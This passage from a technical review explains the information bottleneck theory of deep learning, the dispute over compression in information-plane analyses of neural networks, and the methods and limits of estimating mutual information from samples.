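2. Divide the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals (bins) and replace each unit's activation with the number of its bin. The bins are 0.067 wide, so activations of 0.95 and 0.99 both become 30.
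3. Treat the list of bin numbers as the value t of the layer. A layer of ten units has about 590 trillion possible lists, but at most 4,096 of them occur.
4. Count how many patterns produce each list and divide by 4,096 to get p(t).
5. Compute the entropy of p(t), which equals I(X;T) because the network is deterministic.
6. For each list, average the known label probabilities of the patterns that produce it. This gives p(y|t), from which H(Y|T) and I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) follow.

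If every pattern has its own list, the first coordinate is 12 bits. If there are only two lists, each shared by 2,048 patterns, the first coordinate is 1 bit, and the second depends on how well the two groups match the labels. The second coordinate is computed over all patterns and their true label probabilities, so it corresponds to performance on new data.

The first coordinate changes only because step 2 rounds the activations, since the exact I(X;T) of such a network stays at 12 bits. The plots show the information in these rounded activations, which the network itself does not use.

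### Fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted the layers of all 50 networks at the start of training, after 400 epochs and after 9,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training patterns). At the start, the deeper layers have very little information about the label, I(T;Y), because random weights destroy what the first layers still have. Over the first few hundred epochs, I(T;Y) rises in every layer. This fitting phase is expected because lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(T;Y).

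For the remaining thousands of epochs, which made up most of the training, the layers unexpectedly moved left on the information plane as I(X;T) fell. They called this the compression phase. No term in the training objective rewarded it. The 50 networks also took similar paths and ended at nearby points, although their weights were unrelated.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby connected compression with generalisation because it discards details of the input that are irrelevant to the label. But in their own experiments, compression did not always help. When they trained on 85% of the patterns, information about the label kept rising during compression. When they trained on only 5%, about 205 patterns, compression also occurred, but information about the label fell steeply, and they attributed this overfitting mainly to the compression phase. A fall in I(X;T) can therefore accompany better or worse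 generalisation, depending on which information the network loses.

### Noise in gradient descent as the cause

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for an explanation in the gradients, the adjustments to the weights computed from each batch of examples. For every layer, they compared the size of the average gradient with its standard deviation across batches. Early in training the average was much larger, and the weights drifted steadily in one direction. Once the error was nearly as low as it would get, the standard deviation was larger, and the weights moved almost at random, which they called diffusion. This change happened at about the time the layers turned left in the information plane. When they varied the batch size, the times of the two changes shifted together, in a roughly linear relationship.

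Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby explained the fall in I(X;T) with a mechanism borrowed from physics. Random motion under a constraint, here that the training error stays low, settles into the distribution with the most entropy. They argued that this also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given the layer. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) is fixed at 12 bits, I(X;T) must fall as H(X|T) rises.

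The two changes happen at about the same time, which is good evidence that they are related but weaker evidence that one causes the other, since both could result from the error levelling off. The mechanism is also missing a step between the entropy of the weights and the uncertainty about the input. Random changes to the weights cannot by themselves reduce the exact I(X;T). At most, they can push activations into the same bins.

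### The bound and the benefit of depth

Because the distribution of the task was known, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby could also compute the theoretical curve and compare the trained layers with it. With enough training data, the layers ended on or fairly close to the curve, and larger training sets brought them to higher points. They also tested the layers against the equations of 1999. From each layer's actual p(y|t), they calculated the encoder that the top equation gives for a given β, found the β that fit best, and measured how far the layer's real encoder was from the calculated one. The match was close, with a different β for different layers.

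An ordinary network could not match the equation exactly, because it sends each input to one place with certainty, while for any finite β the equation gives every input some chance of landing in every group. Tishby and Zaslavsky had remarked in 2015 that getting closer to the limit requires random mappings between layers.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's last claim is that depth shortens training. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers and found that the deeper ones converged in far fewer epochs. They again explained this by diffusion. If the time needed to lose information by random motion grows exponentially with the amount lost, it is faster to split the loss across several layers. Losing nine bits in one layer would take on the order of 2⁹ = 512 units of time. Three layers that lose three bits each would need 8 units apiece, or 24 in total even if they went one after another.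 This benefit is in training time, and a deep network may have other advantages, such as representing a function with fewer units. The speed-up was observed in these small networks, but the explanation for it depends on diffusion being the cause of compression.

### Opening the black box, and the single neuron

Tishby presented the results at a conference in Berlin in the summer of 2017, and a video of the talk spread quickly among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote to him that it was rare to hear a talk with a really original idea "that may be the answer to a really major puzzle". The puzzle was why networks with so many adjustable weights generalise instead of memorising their training examples. Tishby answered in Quanta Magazine that forgetting is the most important part of learning.

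The information plane was appealing because it gave two numbers for each layer, in the same unit for every architecture, with a theoretical optimum to compare them with. Before that, anyone who watched a network train saw little except the error going down. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* attributes the attraction to the idea that one could read the reason for good generalisation off a chart, and counts over 700 citations of the 2017 paper before it had passed peer review. Tishby and his student later trained networks with 330,000 connections on images of handwritten digits and again reported two phases, which convinced Tishby that the phenomenon was general. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, soon found that the claims about compression do not hold in general.

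The information plane describes each layer as a whole. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the interpretation of a single neuron "practically meaningless". They argued that diffusion leaves the final weights largely random. Networks that had converged to nearly the same point in the plane had almost uncorrelated weights, and they inferred that the number of different networks that perform about equally well is exponential in the number of weights. A unit's role in one network therefore reveals nothing about the unit in the same position in another. Shwartz-Ziv kept the remark about single neurons in the 2021 version.

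The evidence shows only that a unit's role does not carry over from one training run to another, so a description of one unit is not a general fact about networks trained on the task. The unit may still have a describable role in its own network. Kamimura's two symmetry units had such a role, which was readable from their mirrored weights. The information plane could not have revealed it, because I(X;T) and I(T;Y) stay the same under any invertible re-coding of the layer, including one that changes what every unit does.

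## The dispute over compression, from 2018

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found their compression phase in small networks of tanh units, although ReLU units were already the usual choice in practice. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and five colleagues repeated the experiment, then changed it one part at a time. They concluded that three claims do not hold in general: that training consists of a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression makes networks generalise, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression.

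### From tanh to ReLU

Saxe and colleagues reproduced both phases using the original code, a tanh network and 30 bins. They then put ReLU units in the hidden layers. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so there is no obvious range to divide into bins. After training, they found the largest activation any unit had reached during training and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer, which still used units that saturate at both ends, compressed. Both networks classified new patterns well.

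The tiny network or the bins could have caused the result, so they also trained larger networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Instead of binning, they calculated how much information would survive if Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 were added to each activation. Their formula uses the distances between the activation vectors of different images, because noise makes two images hard to tell apart only if their vectors are close. The tanh layers compressed again and the ReLU layers did not, though each result came from a single training run. A third method, based on the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbours, gave the same contrast on the original task. Softsign units, which saturate at both ends but more gently than tanh, also compressed modestly, while softplus units, which are a smoothed version of ReLU, did not compress.

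### A network with one hidden unit

A model with three neurons explains the contrast. The input X is a single Gaussian number with variance 1. The hidden unit multiplies it by a weight w and applies its function f, and T is the number of the bin that the activation falls into. (The third neuron is the output, which plays no part in the calculation.) The input determines the bin, so H(T|X) is zero and

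I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of bin i. If the bin runs from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, this is the probability that X lies between f⁻¹(bᵢ)/w and f⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w, which one can look up for a Gaussian. The table gives the results for 30 tanh bins and, as an example, ReLU bins that are one unit wide:

| Weight w | tanh, bits | ReLU, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
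| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

At a weight of 0.1, the tanh activations stay close to zero and occupy only a few bins. At a weight of 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. At 10, about 87% of inputs land in the two outermost bins. With still larger weights, the bin depends only on the input's sign, so the information is 1 bit.

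ReLU sends all negative inputs to zero, whatever the weight, but spreads the positive inputs out without limit as the weight grows. Each doubling of a large weight distributes the positive inputs over twice as many bins, which adds 1 bit for half of the inputs, or about half a bit on average.

Training a tanh network almost inevitably increases its weights, because with small weights the units stay in the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, where the whole network can compute only a linear function. Saxe and colleagues plotted the activations during training and found that those in the last three layers ended up mostly in the top and bottom bins. Saturated units also pass back very small gradients, which is another explanation for the slow training during compression.

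### How the bins determine the result

If the input is continuous, the exact mutual information in this model is infinite. Halving the width of the bins adds about 1 bit, because it splits each bin into two roughly equally probable halves, and this can be repeated without limit. In the formula for continuous variables, H(T) − H(T|X), the second term makes the result infinite. A known input fixes the activation at a single point, which has an entropy of minus infinity on a continuous scale.

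A finite result therefore requires bins or added noise, neither of which is part of the network. The 2017 task has a finite set of patterns, so the exact value is a constant 12 bits. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest tanh layers near the output lost information, at the very end of training, when saturated activations had become identical at that precision.

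A different choice of bins can also make compression disappear. In the same tanh network, spacing the bins evenly along the incoming sum instead of the activation made them much narrower near activations of −1 and 1, and most layers then showed no compression.

The measurement also loses two properties that had made mutual information attractive. One is its indifference to re-coding. Take a linear unit with weight w, an input of variance 1 and assumed noise of variance σ². Its information is

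I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

With w = 1 and σ² = 1, the measured information is 0.5 bits. Multiplying the weight by 10 and dividing the next layer's weight by 10 raises it to 3.3 bits, although the network still computes the same output for every input and so generalises identically.

The other property is the data processing inequality. A layer computes its activations from the previous layer's exact activations, not from their binned versions, so its binned version can contain more information about the input than the previous layer's. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a review by Bernhard Geiger, describes a network whose third hidden layer has two units and whose fourth has twelve. Throughout training, the fourth layer's measured information about the input was higher than the third's, because twelve units offer more combinations of bins.

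The 2019 journal version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* begins its argument with the point that the mutual information is infinite. It adds that more accurate estimators would not solve the problem, because there is no finite value for them to approach.

### Compression without randomness

Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness of stochastic gradient descent by computing each update from the whole training set. The tanh networks still compressed robustly, so random updates are not necessary for compression. The ReLU networks still did not compress.

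The gradients' change from drift to diffusion also turned out to be unrelated to compression. It occurred in every network they examined, including ReLU and linear networks that never compressed. At the start of training, the weights are small and nearly all examples require larger ones, so their gradients point in similar directions. Near the minimum of the error, the average gradient approaches zero by definition, but the gradients for individual examples still point in different directions.

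To test the link with generalisation, they used deep linear networks, whose units pass on their sums unchanged. A "teacher" network with random weights produced the labels, with some noise, and a "student" network learned from these examples. With Gaussian inputs and assumed Gaussian noise, the formula above extends to whole layers, so the information can be calculated exactly without bins. Together with the earlier networks, the students supplied all four combinations of compression and generalisation:

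| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network, standard training set | tanh network, 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; one linear student | another linear student |

The two linear students had similar information about the input during training, yet one overfitted substantially and the other very little. These cases show that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. They do not settle whether compression helps in some kinds of network.

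Good generalisation still seems to require that a network ignore inputs that are pure noise. The last experiment tested this with a linear student that had 30 inputs relevant to the label and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning about the relevant ones, rather than in a separate phase afterwards. The layer's total information about the input kept rising. The horizontal axis of the information plane shows only this total, so the network can discard irrelevant details without moving left on the plane.

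### The reply, and bins that adapt

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded to the paper in the public review forum while it was under review for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. In a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the noise-based and nearest-neighbour estimates, which still showed no compression in ReLU layers. Another group later applied a new estimator, EDGE, to the ReLU example and found both phases.

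Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) made a more specific criticism in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. In a ReLU network, the largest activation can differ by a factor of up to 100 between layers and between stages of training. If the overall maximum sets the bins, some layers fall almost entirely into the lowest bin for part of the training, and changes within them go undetected. Chelombiev and colleagues therefore drew new bins for each layer at each stage, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They scaled the noise in the noise-based estimate to the layer's largest activation.

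They trained 50 networks of each type on the 2017 task, with different initial weights. Some ReLU networks compressed, some only gained information about the input, and some did neither. In some, compression came first. On average, the ReLU networks neither gained nor lost much information about the input. Three other types of unit that do not saturate at both ends (ELU, Swish and a centred softplus) did compress on average, though less than tanh. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made the ReLU networks compress strongly and prevented overfitting.

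The experiments show that compression does not require saturation at both ends, and they confirm that networks can learn without compression. Among the ReLU networks, accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers. Geiger finds the output-layer correlation unsurprising, because a classifier uses fewer distinct output patterns as it grows more confident.

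Adaptive bins also change what is measured. In the ReLU column of the table above, they would widen along with the activations, so the measured information would be the same however large or small the weight. This removes the effect of activation growth, which appears as a gain in information when the bins are fixed. Neither choice is the correct one, because the network itself does not bin its activations.

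### Noise and rounding inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;T) finite by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, during training as well as measurement. Because the noise passes on to later layers, the data processing inequality holds again and I(X;T) describes the network as it actually runs. With moderate noise, the network is close to an ordinary one. On 10,000 digit images, a network without noise made about 50 errors, and one with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 made 51. Performance collapsed only at 0.5, with about 2,200 errors.

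Their smallest example is a single noisy tanh unit with four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and the input 3 to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs produce the same activation and the unit carries no information. As the weight grows, the activations move apart, and complete separation gives 2 bits. Then the three activations of the first class reach the lower limit of tanh one after another and merge. At most 1.5 bits remain after the first merger and 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label, after the second. The measured information dipped at both mergers.

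With more noise, the three activations of the first class are indistinguishable from the start. The activations still cluster in the same way, but the information only rises, as the two classes separate. Compression therefore depends on how large the distances between activations are relative to the noise.

Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same in a noisy version of the 2017 network. Its fifth layer has three units, so its activity can be plotted in a cube. The points for different inputs first spread out, and the information rose. From about epoch 80 the points gathered in clusters, most containing a single class, and the information fell. Saturation later pushed the points into opposite corners of the cube. When the researchers added a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and of equal length, few units saturated and the compression almost vanished. This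 network reached 98% accuracy on new patterns, against 97% for the network that compressed. The compressing network's test loss also began to rise around epoch 3,200, while its later layers were still compressing.

Saturation is one of several causes of clustering. A noisy linear network on the same task also compressed, because it projected its inputs into few dimensions, where they formed clusters. The corresponding ReLU network showed almost no compression, because its points gathered at zero but also moved outwards without limit.

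Goldfeld and colleagues then computed the binned entropy for these noisy networks. Its values differed from the true mutual information, but the two rose and fell at the same times. Binned entropy tends to be low when a layer's activations cluster in a few bins and higher when they scatter across many. They concluded that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks had measured clustering. On this reading, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw a real change in the network, but not a loss of information about the input.

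Lorenzen and colleagues built binning into the network instead of adding noise. During training, they rounded each activation to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values before passing it to the next layer. Because the next layer receives only the rounded values, the mutual information is finite and can be calculated exactly. On the 2017 task, the output layer compressed in every experiment. With tanh units, the last hidden layer also compressed, but the earlier ones did not. With ReLU units, no hidden layer compressed. Larger networks lost no information even with coarse rounding, because they had so many units that different inputs still produced different patterns of activation.

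These exact results partly support both sides. Compression in a tanh network can be real, but it occurs in fewer layers than the 2017 plots suggested, and the ReLU result of Saxe and colleagues is not an artefact of their binning.

### Labels without uncertainty

The theoretical curve also has problems when the input determines the label, as it does for nearly every image in an ordinary classification task. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, 2019) describes three. The first is that the curve is then the straight line with a corner described in the previous section, so minimising I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) for different values of β cannot trace it out. Squaring I(X;T) solves this problem because each additional bit about the input then increases the squared term by more than the previous bit did.

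The second problem is that every point on the line has an uninteresting solution. Suppose the input determines a binary label whose two values are equally likely. A representation that gives the correct label half the time, at random, and a blank otherwise has 0.5 bits of information about the input and 0.5 bits about the label. It is theoretically optimal, but it captures no structure in the input beyond the label.

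The third concerns the layers of a network. If the output is nearly always right, it contains almost all the information about the label, and by the data processing inequality so does every earlier layer. All layers are then at the same height in the information plane and differ only in how much information they keep about the input. Contrary to Tishby and Zaslavsky's conjecture, they cannot each make a different trade-off between compression and prediction.

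Kolchinsky showed that these difficulties persist approximately when labels are almost deterministic, and demonstrated them on MNIST. The labels in the 2017 task were also almost deterministic. The finding that the layers matched different values of β is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because near a corner a small change in position corresponds to a large range of β.

### What the conflicting results have in common

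By 2021 the experimental results were divided. Geiger lists twenty sets of experiments, of which six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the five that did not find compression was by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi, on idealised networks of infinite width.

Geiger argues that many of these results do not really conflict. Different estimators measure different quantities, even though the plots have the same axis labels, so a plot made with one estimator cannot refute a plot made with another. But most of the estimators depend on distances between activation vectors. Estimators based on binning, assumed noise or nearest neighbours all give a lower value when the vectors move closer together relative to a fixed scale.

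The vectors can move closer together by forming tight clusters or by shrinking as a whole set. Saturating units tend to produce clusters, and a penalty on large weights tends to produce shrinking. Shrinking cannot explain the adaptive estimates of Chelombiev and colleagues, because the scale of those estimates shrinks along with the vectors. Some other estimates are harder to interpret in terms of distances. For example, one study trained a second network to reconstruct images from the activations, and it is not clear how its estimate relates to the distances between vectors.

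Networks whose activations take only a few values are an exception, since their mutual information is finite and a fall means a real loss of information. Results for these networks also differ. In networks with weights and activations of −1 or 1, all layers fitted and compressed at the same time rather than in separate phases. In another type of binary network, whose units switch on at random with a probability set by their input, information about the network's input rose throughout training.

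Estimates on the vertical axis are safer but can also be wrong. Geiger cites a study of digit recognition that estimated only about 1 bit of label information in the last layer of a network with 97% accuracy. With ten equally common digits, that accuracy requires at least about 3 bits, so the estimate must be wrong.

Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it. Wide layers often keep every image in the data set distinct throughout training, as do convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. Networks with these layers still perform very well, so a good representation need not be a minimal sufficient statistic, although the theory started from the idea that it is.

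In his 2021 thesis, Shwartz-Ziv continued to defend all three claims, that training has two phases, that diffusion causes compression, and that compression helps generalisation. He pointed to several studies that found compression in ReLU and convolutional networks, and to the flaw in using one range of bins for a whole training run. He answered the objection about infinite information by saying that one can add noise for the measurement alone, since Goldfeld and colleagues had shown that a noisy network approximates the deterministic one well. Networks designed to be invertible discard no information and still classify well. He suggested that their layers gradually separate relevant from irrelevant components so that the final step can drop the irrelevant ones.

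Some of this evidence supports him less than he suggests. He counts Goldfeld and colleagues among those who observed compression with ReLU units, but their ReLU version of the 2017 network showed almost none. The suggestion about invertible networks also partly abandons the original claim, since separating components changes how a layer arranges information, which I(X;T) does not measure. The diffusion account has the weakest support of the three, because compression also occurs in training without random updates.

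Geiger still considers the information plane useful as a picture of geometry. It uses two numbers per epoch to summarise how a layer's points cluster and how well the classes separate, and it can reveal effects of regularisation that are not visible in the accuracy. This use is limited in large layers, as Goldfeld and colleagues found with a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Even when they rounded every activation to one of two values, nearly all of the 10,000 test images had a unique pattern in every layer, so the binned entropy stayed at its maximum throughout training. The distances between activation vectors nevertheless showed that images of the same digit were moving closer together. After one epoch, these distances already distinguished most same-digit pairs from pairs of different digits in the two fully connected layers.

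## Estimating mutual information from samples, and its limits

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby could run every possible input through their network, and they knew the probability of each label. Neither is possible with photographs or sentences. A researcher instead has N samples, each a pair such as an input and the activations it produces, and must estimate the mutual information from them. Every estimation method assumes something about how probability is distributed between the samples.

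### Bins, bumps and neighbours

The simplest method is the binning of 2017, which takes the share of samples in each cell (each combination of bins) as its probability. This assumes that there are enough samples to visit the cells repeatedly. Ten neurons in 30 bins each make about 6 × 10¹⁴ cells. If the activations spread evenly, 4,096 inputs would almost certainly all land in separate cells, and the estimate would be 12 bits. It would also be 12 bits if the activations were pure noise with no relation to the input, because noise too would give every input its own cell. The label fares no better. A cell with one input has one label, so the count leaves no uncertainty about it, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. (The 2017 plots fell below 12 bits because saturated tanh units crowd into a few bins.)

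*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a general bound on the number of samples needed. If each variable has a range of A and the smallest features of the probability density have size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)ᴷ samples, where K is the total number of dimensions of both variables. With ten dimensions and features a tenth of the range, that means far more than 10 billion samples.

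Kernel density estimation replaces the cells with a smooth bump, usually Gaussian, around each sample. The average of the bumps is the estimated density, and the average of its negative logarithm at the samples estimates the entropy. This removes the bin edges, but the user still has to choose the width of the bumps. If they are too narrow to overlap, every sample looks unique again, and if they are too wide, they blur real structure. One way to choose the width is to maximize the probability of held-out samples. The noise-based estimates of Saxe and colleagues are closely related, since adding Gaussian noise to a layer amounts to putting a bump around each activation vector.

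Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, let the data set the scale. Their estimator makes the following calculation for each sample (x, t):

1. Find the distance ε to the k-th nearest other sample, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in t.
2. Count the samples whose x lies closer than ε, whatever their t. Call this number nₓ.
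3. Count the samples whose t lies closer than ε, whatever their x. Call this number nₜ.

The estimate is roughly the average of log₂[kN / (nₓnₜ)], although the exact formula uses the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. With 10,000 samples and k = 4, independent variables would give counts of around 200 each, because a box that holds 2% of the x-values and 2% of the t-values would then hold 0.04% of the pairs, or 4 pairs. The estimate is then 0 bits. If the counts are only 20 each, the box holds far more pairs than chance would predict, and the estimate is about 6.6 bits.

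*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains that estimating the three entropies H(X), H(T) and H(X,T) separately would leave errors that probably do not cancel. Using the same distance for all three removes most of the error. The rest comes from assuming that the density is constant within each small neighbourhood. This assumption fails for strongly dependent variables, whose samples lie along a thin curve that leaves most of the neighbourhood empty. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) showed that the number of samples the estimator needs then grows exponentially with the true mutual information. The estimate also cannot go much above log₂(N/k), which is 11.3 bits in the example, because at least k − 1 samples always lie closer than ε in both x and t.

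This method also fails in high dimensions. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) generated pairs of Gaussian variables that shared 1 bit of information through a single dimension, then added unrelated dimensions to both. With 13 or more dimensions per variable, the Kraskov estimator did not come within 0.1 bits of the true value at any sample size up to 10,000. It relies on distances between neighbouring samples, and the unrelated dimensions determine which samples count as neighbours.

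### Training a network to estimate

One can also skip the densities and train a second network, the critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. A real pair is an input with its own activations, and a shuffled pair is an input with the activations of some other input. If X and T are independent, the two kinds look the same. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *MINE*, used a formula by Donsker and Varadhan in which the critic gives each pair a score f:

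I(X;T) ≥ E[f] over real pairs − ln E[eᶠ] over shuffled pairs

Every critic gives a valid lower bound in nats, and the best critic's bound equals the true value. The method assumes that the critic is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to come close to the best one.

The bound is valid for true averages, but a researcher has only sample averages, and a few very rare pairs can dominate an average of exponentials. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, analyse the worst case. Suppose a critic scores 100 on each of 128 real pairs and 0 on each of 128 shuffled ones. The formula then yields 100 nats. But if one in every 128 possible shuffled pairs would also score 100, a sample of 128 would still contain none of them more than a third of the time. The true value of the second term would then be 100 − ln 128, and the true bound only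 ln 128, or 4.85 nats (7 bits). McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof by Belghazi and colleagues that a moderate number of samples is enough, which applied a standard inequality to the scores where it needed one for their exponentials.

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this by setting a multiple-choice question. The critic sees one input together with the activations of K inputs and must pick the matching ones. If L is its average cross-entropy in bits, then

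I(X;T) ≥ log₂ K − L.

With 512 candidates, the InfoNCE lower bound on mutual information is 9 bits minus the critic's loss. A critic that assigns every candidate the same probability has a loss of 9 bits, so the bound is zero. One that always assigns 50% to the right candidate has a loss of 1 bit, which gives a bound of 8 bits. A perfect critic gives the maximum of 9 bits, whether the layer has 12 bits of information about the input or 1,000. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound, and pointed out that the value MINE computes from samples is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

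Poole and colleagues also compared the bounds by bias, the average error, and variance, the scatter from batch to batch. A bound by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan replaces the logarithm in the formula above with a straight line, so for a given critic the sample estimate of the bound is correct on average. The rare pairs still dominate the estimate, however, and its variance is high when the mutual information is large. InfoNCE has low variance but cannot exceed log K. Poole and colleagues built a family of bounds between these two with a ceiling of log(K/α), where α = 1 gives InfoNCE. In a test with batches of 64 and a nonlinear relation between the variables, α = 0.01 worked best. That setting raises the ceiling from 6 bits to 12.6 but also increases the variance. None of the bounds had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch small, even though the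 critic saw fresh samples at every step and so could not memorise them.

### What it would take to certify 30 bits

McAllester and Stratos proved that a better estimator cannot remove the problem entirely. If a method's estimate from N samples is below the true mutual information with 99% probability for every possible distribution, then for N of 50 or more, its estimate is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability, whatever the distribution.

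The proof uses entropy, because a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Given a distribution with a vast number of possible values, McAllester and Stratos construct a second one that keeps the most common values and spreads the remaining probability over a limited number of others. The second distribution has on the order of N² values in total, where N is the number of samples. In N draws from either distribution, probably none of the rare values appears twice, so the counts cannot distinguish the two. The second distribution's entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that gives a valid lower bound for the second distribution must therefore give an equally small bound for the original.

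The Donsker-Varadhan bound has a stricter limit of ln N, which also applies to MINE if its estimate must be a guaranteed lower bound. Certifying 30 bits under this limit takes at least 2³⁰ samples, or about 1.07 billion, and InfoNCE would need as many candidates in each classification question. The general theorem is weaker. It rules out certifying 30 bits only with fewer than about 2,700 samples, and it does not guarantee that any method will succeed with more.

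Both limits concern guarantees that hold for every distribution. McAllester and Stratos therefore proposed an estimate without a guarantee. They train one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from T, and subtract the second cross-entropy from the first. When H(X) is known, as with balanced labels, such a subtraction gives a lower bound. Here the first term is itself an overestimate, so the result can err in either direction. They tested it on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, in batches of 128, and converted to bits the results are:

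| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

The comparison makes every estimator look better than it would in practice, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one to come as close as possible to the known answer. The method in the last column also used Gaussian models for Gaussian data, though a model that assumed the wrong distribution did about as well. On English sentences and their German translations, where the true value is unknown, this method gave an estimate of 55 bits. For sentences paired at random it gave −2.6 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

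### Newer estimators and their assumptions

Recent estimators improve on earlier ones by making stronger assumptions. Gowri and colleagues assume that two variables depend on each other through only a few dimensions. They compress each variable to eight numbers, using networks trained to reconstruct both variables from either set of eight, and then apply the Kraskov estimator to the compressed variables. In their padding test, MINE failed at 25 dimensions and above and InfoNCE at 37 and above, while the new method never needed more than 4,000 samples. The advantage disappeared when every dimension of one variable was correlated with the other. They also applied the method to a protein language model and found that its representations of two proteins carry information about whether the proteins interact.

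Abdelaleem and colleagues make the same assumption but keep InfoNCE and related bounds. For 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits through ten hidden dimensions, they recovered nearly the right value from 256 samples. When the 4 bits were spread over 500 hidden dimensions, about 100,000 samples were not enough. Unlike most others, their procedure includes a check that repeats the estimate on smaller and smaller parts of the data and extrapolates to an infinite sample, much as Strong and colleagues had done for the fly's neuron. If the values do not follow a straight line, the procedure reports a failure instead of a number.

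Other methods assume smooth densities. In *FMMI* (Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues, 2025), a network learns to move shuffled pairs gradually until they are distributed like real ones. The stronger the dependence, the more this movement squeezes the pairs together, and the average squeezing equals the mutual information. MINDE (2024) trains a network to remove noise from samples of one variable, with and without the other as input, and adds up the differences between the two outputs over all noise levels.

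Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that estimates can depend heavily on how smooth the density is. On Gaussian variables with 64 dimensions and 128 nats of mutual information, MINDE estimated about 100 nats. They then transformed each dimension so that its values were evenly distributed between two limits. This transformation is invertible, so the true value stayed at 128 nats, but the estimate dropped to about 50 because the density now had sharp edges. No type of estimator was best in all their tests. Nearest-neighbour estimators were best in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Methods like MINDE were best with many dimensions and high mutual information but needed the most samples. Critic-based estimators worked well on images only after another network had compressed them.

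None of this rescues the horizontal axis of the information plane for an ordinary network with continuous inputs, where the true value is infinite.

### Constant information, better and worse representations

By 2019 several methods trained image networks without labels by maximising an estimate of the mutual information between the representations of two views of an image, much as Becker and Hinton had done with stereograms. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) asked whether mutual information was the reason the resulting representations were so good.

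Tschannen et al. (2020) cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and gave each half its own encoder, a network that was invertible by design. Training therefore could not change the true mutual information between the two representations, and an exact estimate would have stayed constant. But when they trained the encoders to maximise InfoNCE, the estimate rose, and so did the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicted the digit from the representation of the top half. Such a classifier reaches about 85% on the raw pixels. They then trained an encoder of the same invertible design to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible. The classifier's accuracy fell well below its accuracy on raw pixels, even though the encoder preserved all the information in its input.

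The size of the estimate did not explain the quality of the representations either. A critic with a single weight matrix produced better representations than a small neural network, although the network gave a tighter version of the Nguyen bound. Tschannen and colleagues also trained two kinds of encoder to the same estimate, and a linear classifier did clearly better with the convolutional one, even though both kinds reach about 94% accuracy when trained with labels. A simple critic can score well only if the encoders represent what the two halves share in a form it can use, and that form evidently suits a linear classifier too. The improvement therefore came from the critic's limits, which a perfect estimator of mutual information would not have.

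## Information carried by single neurons, from 2018

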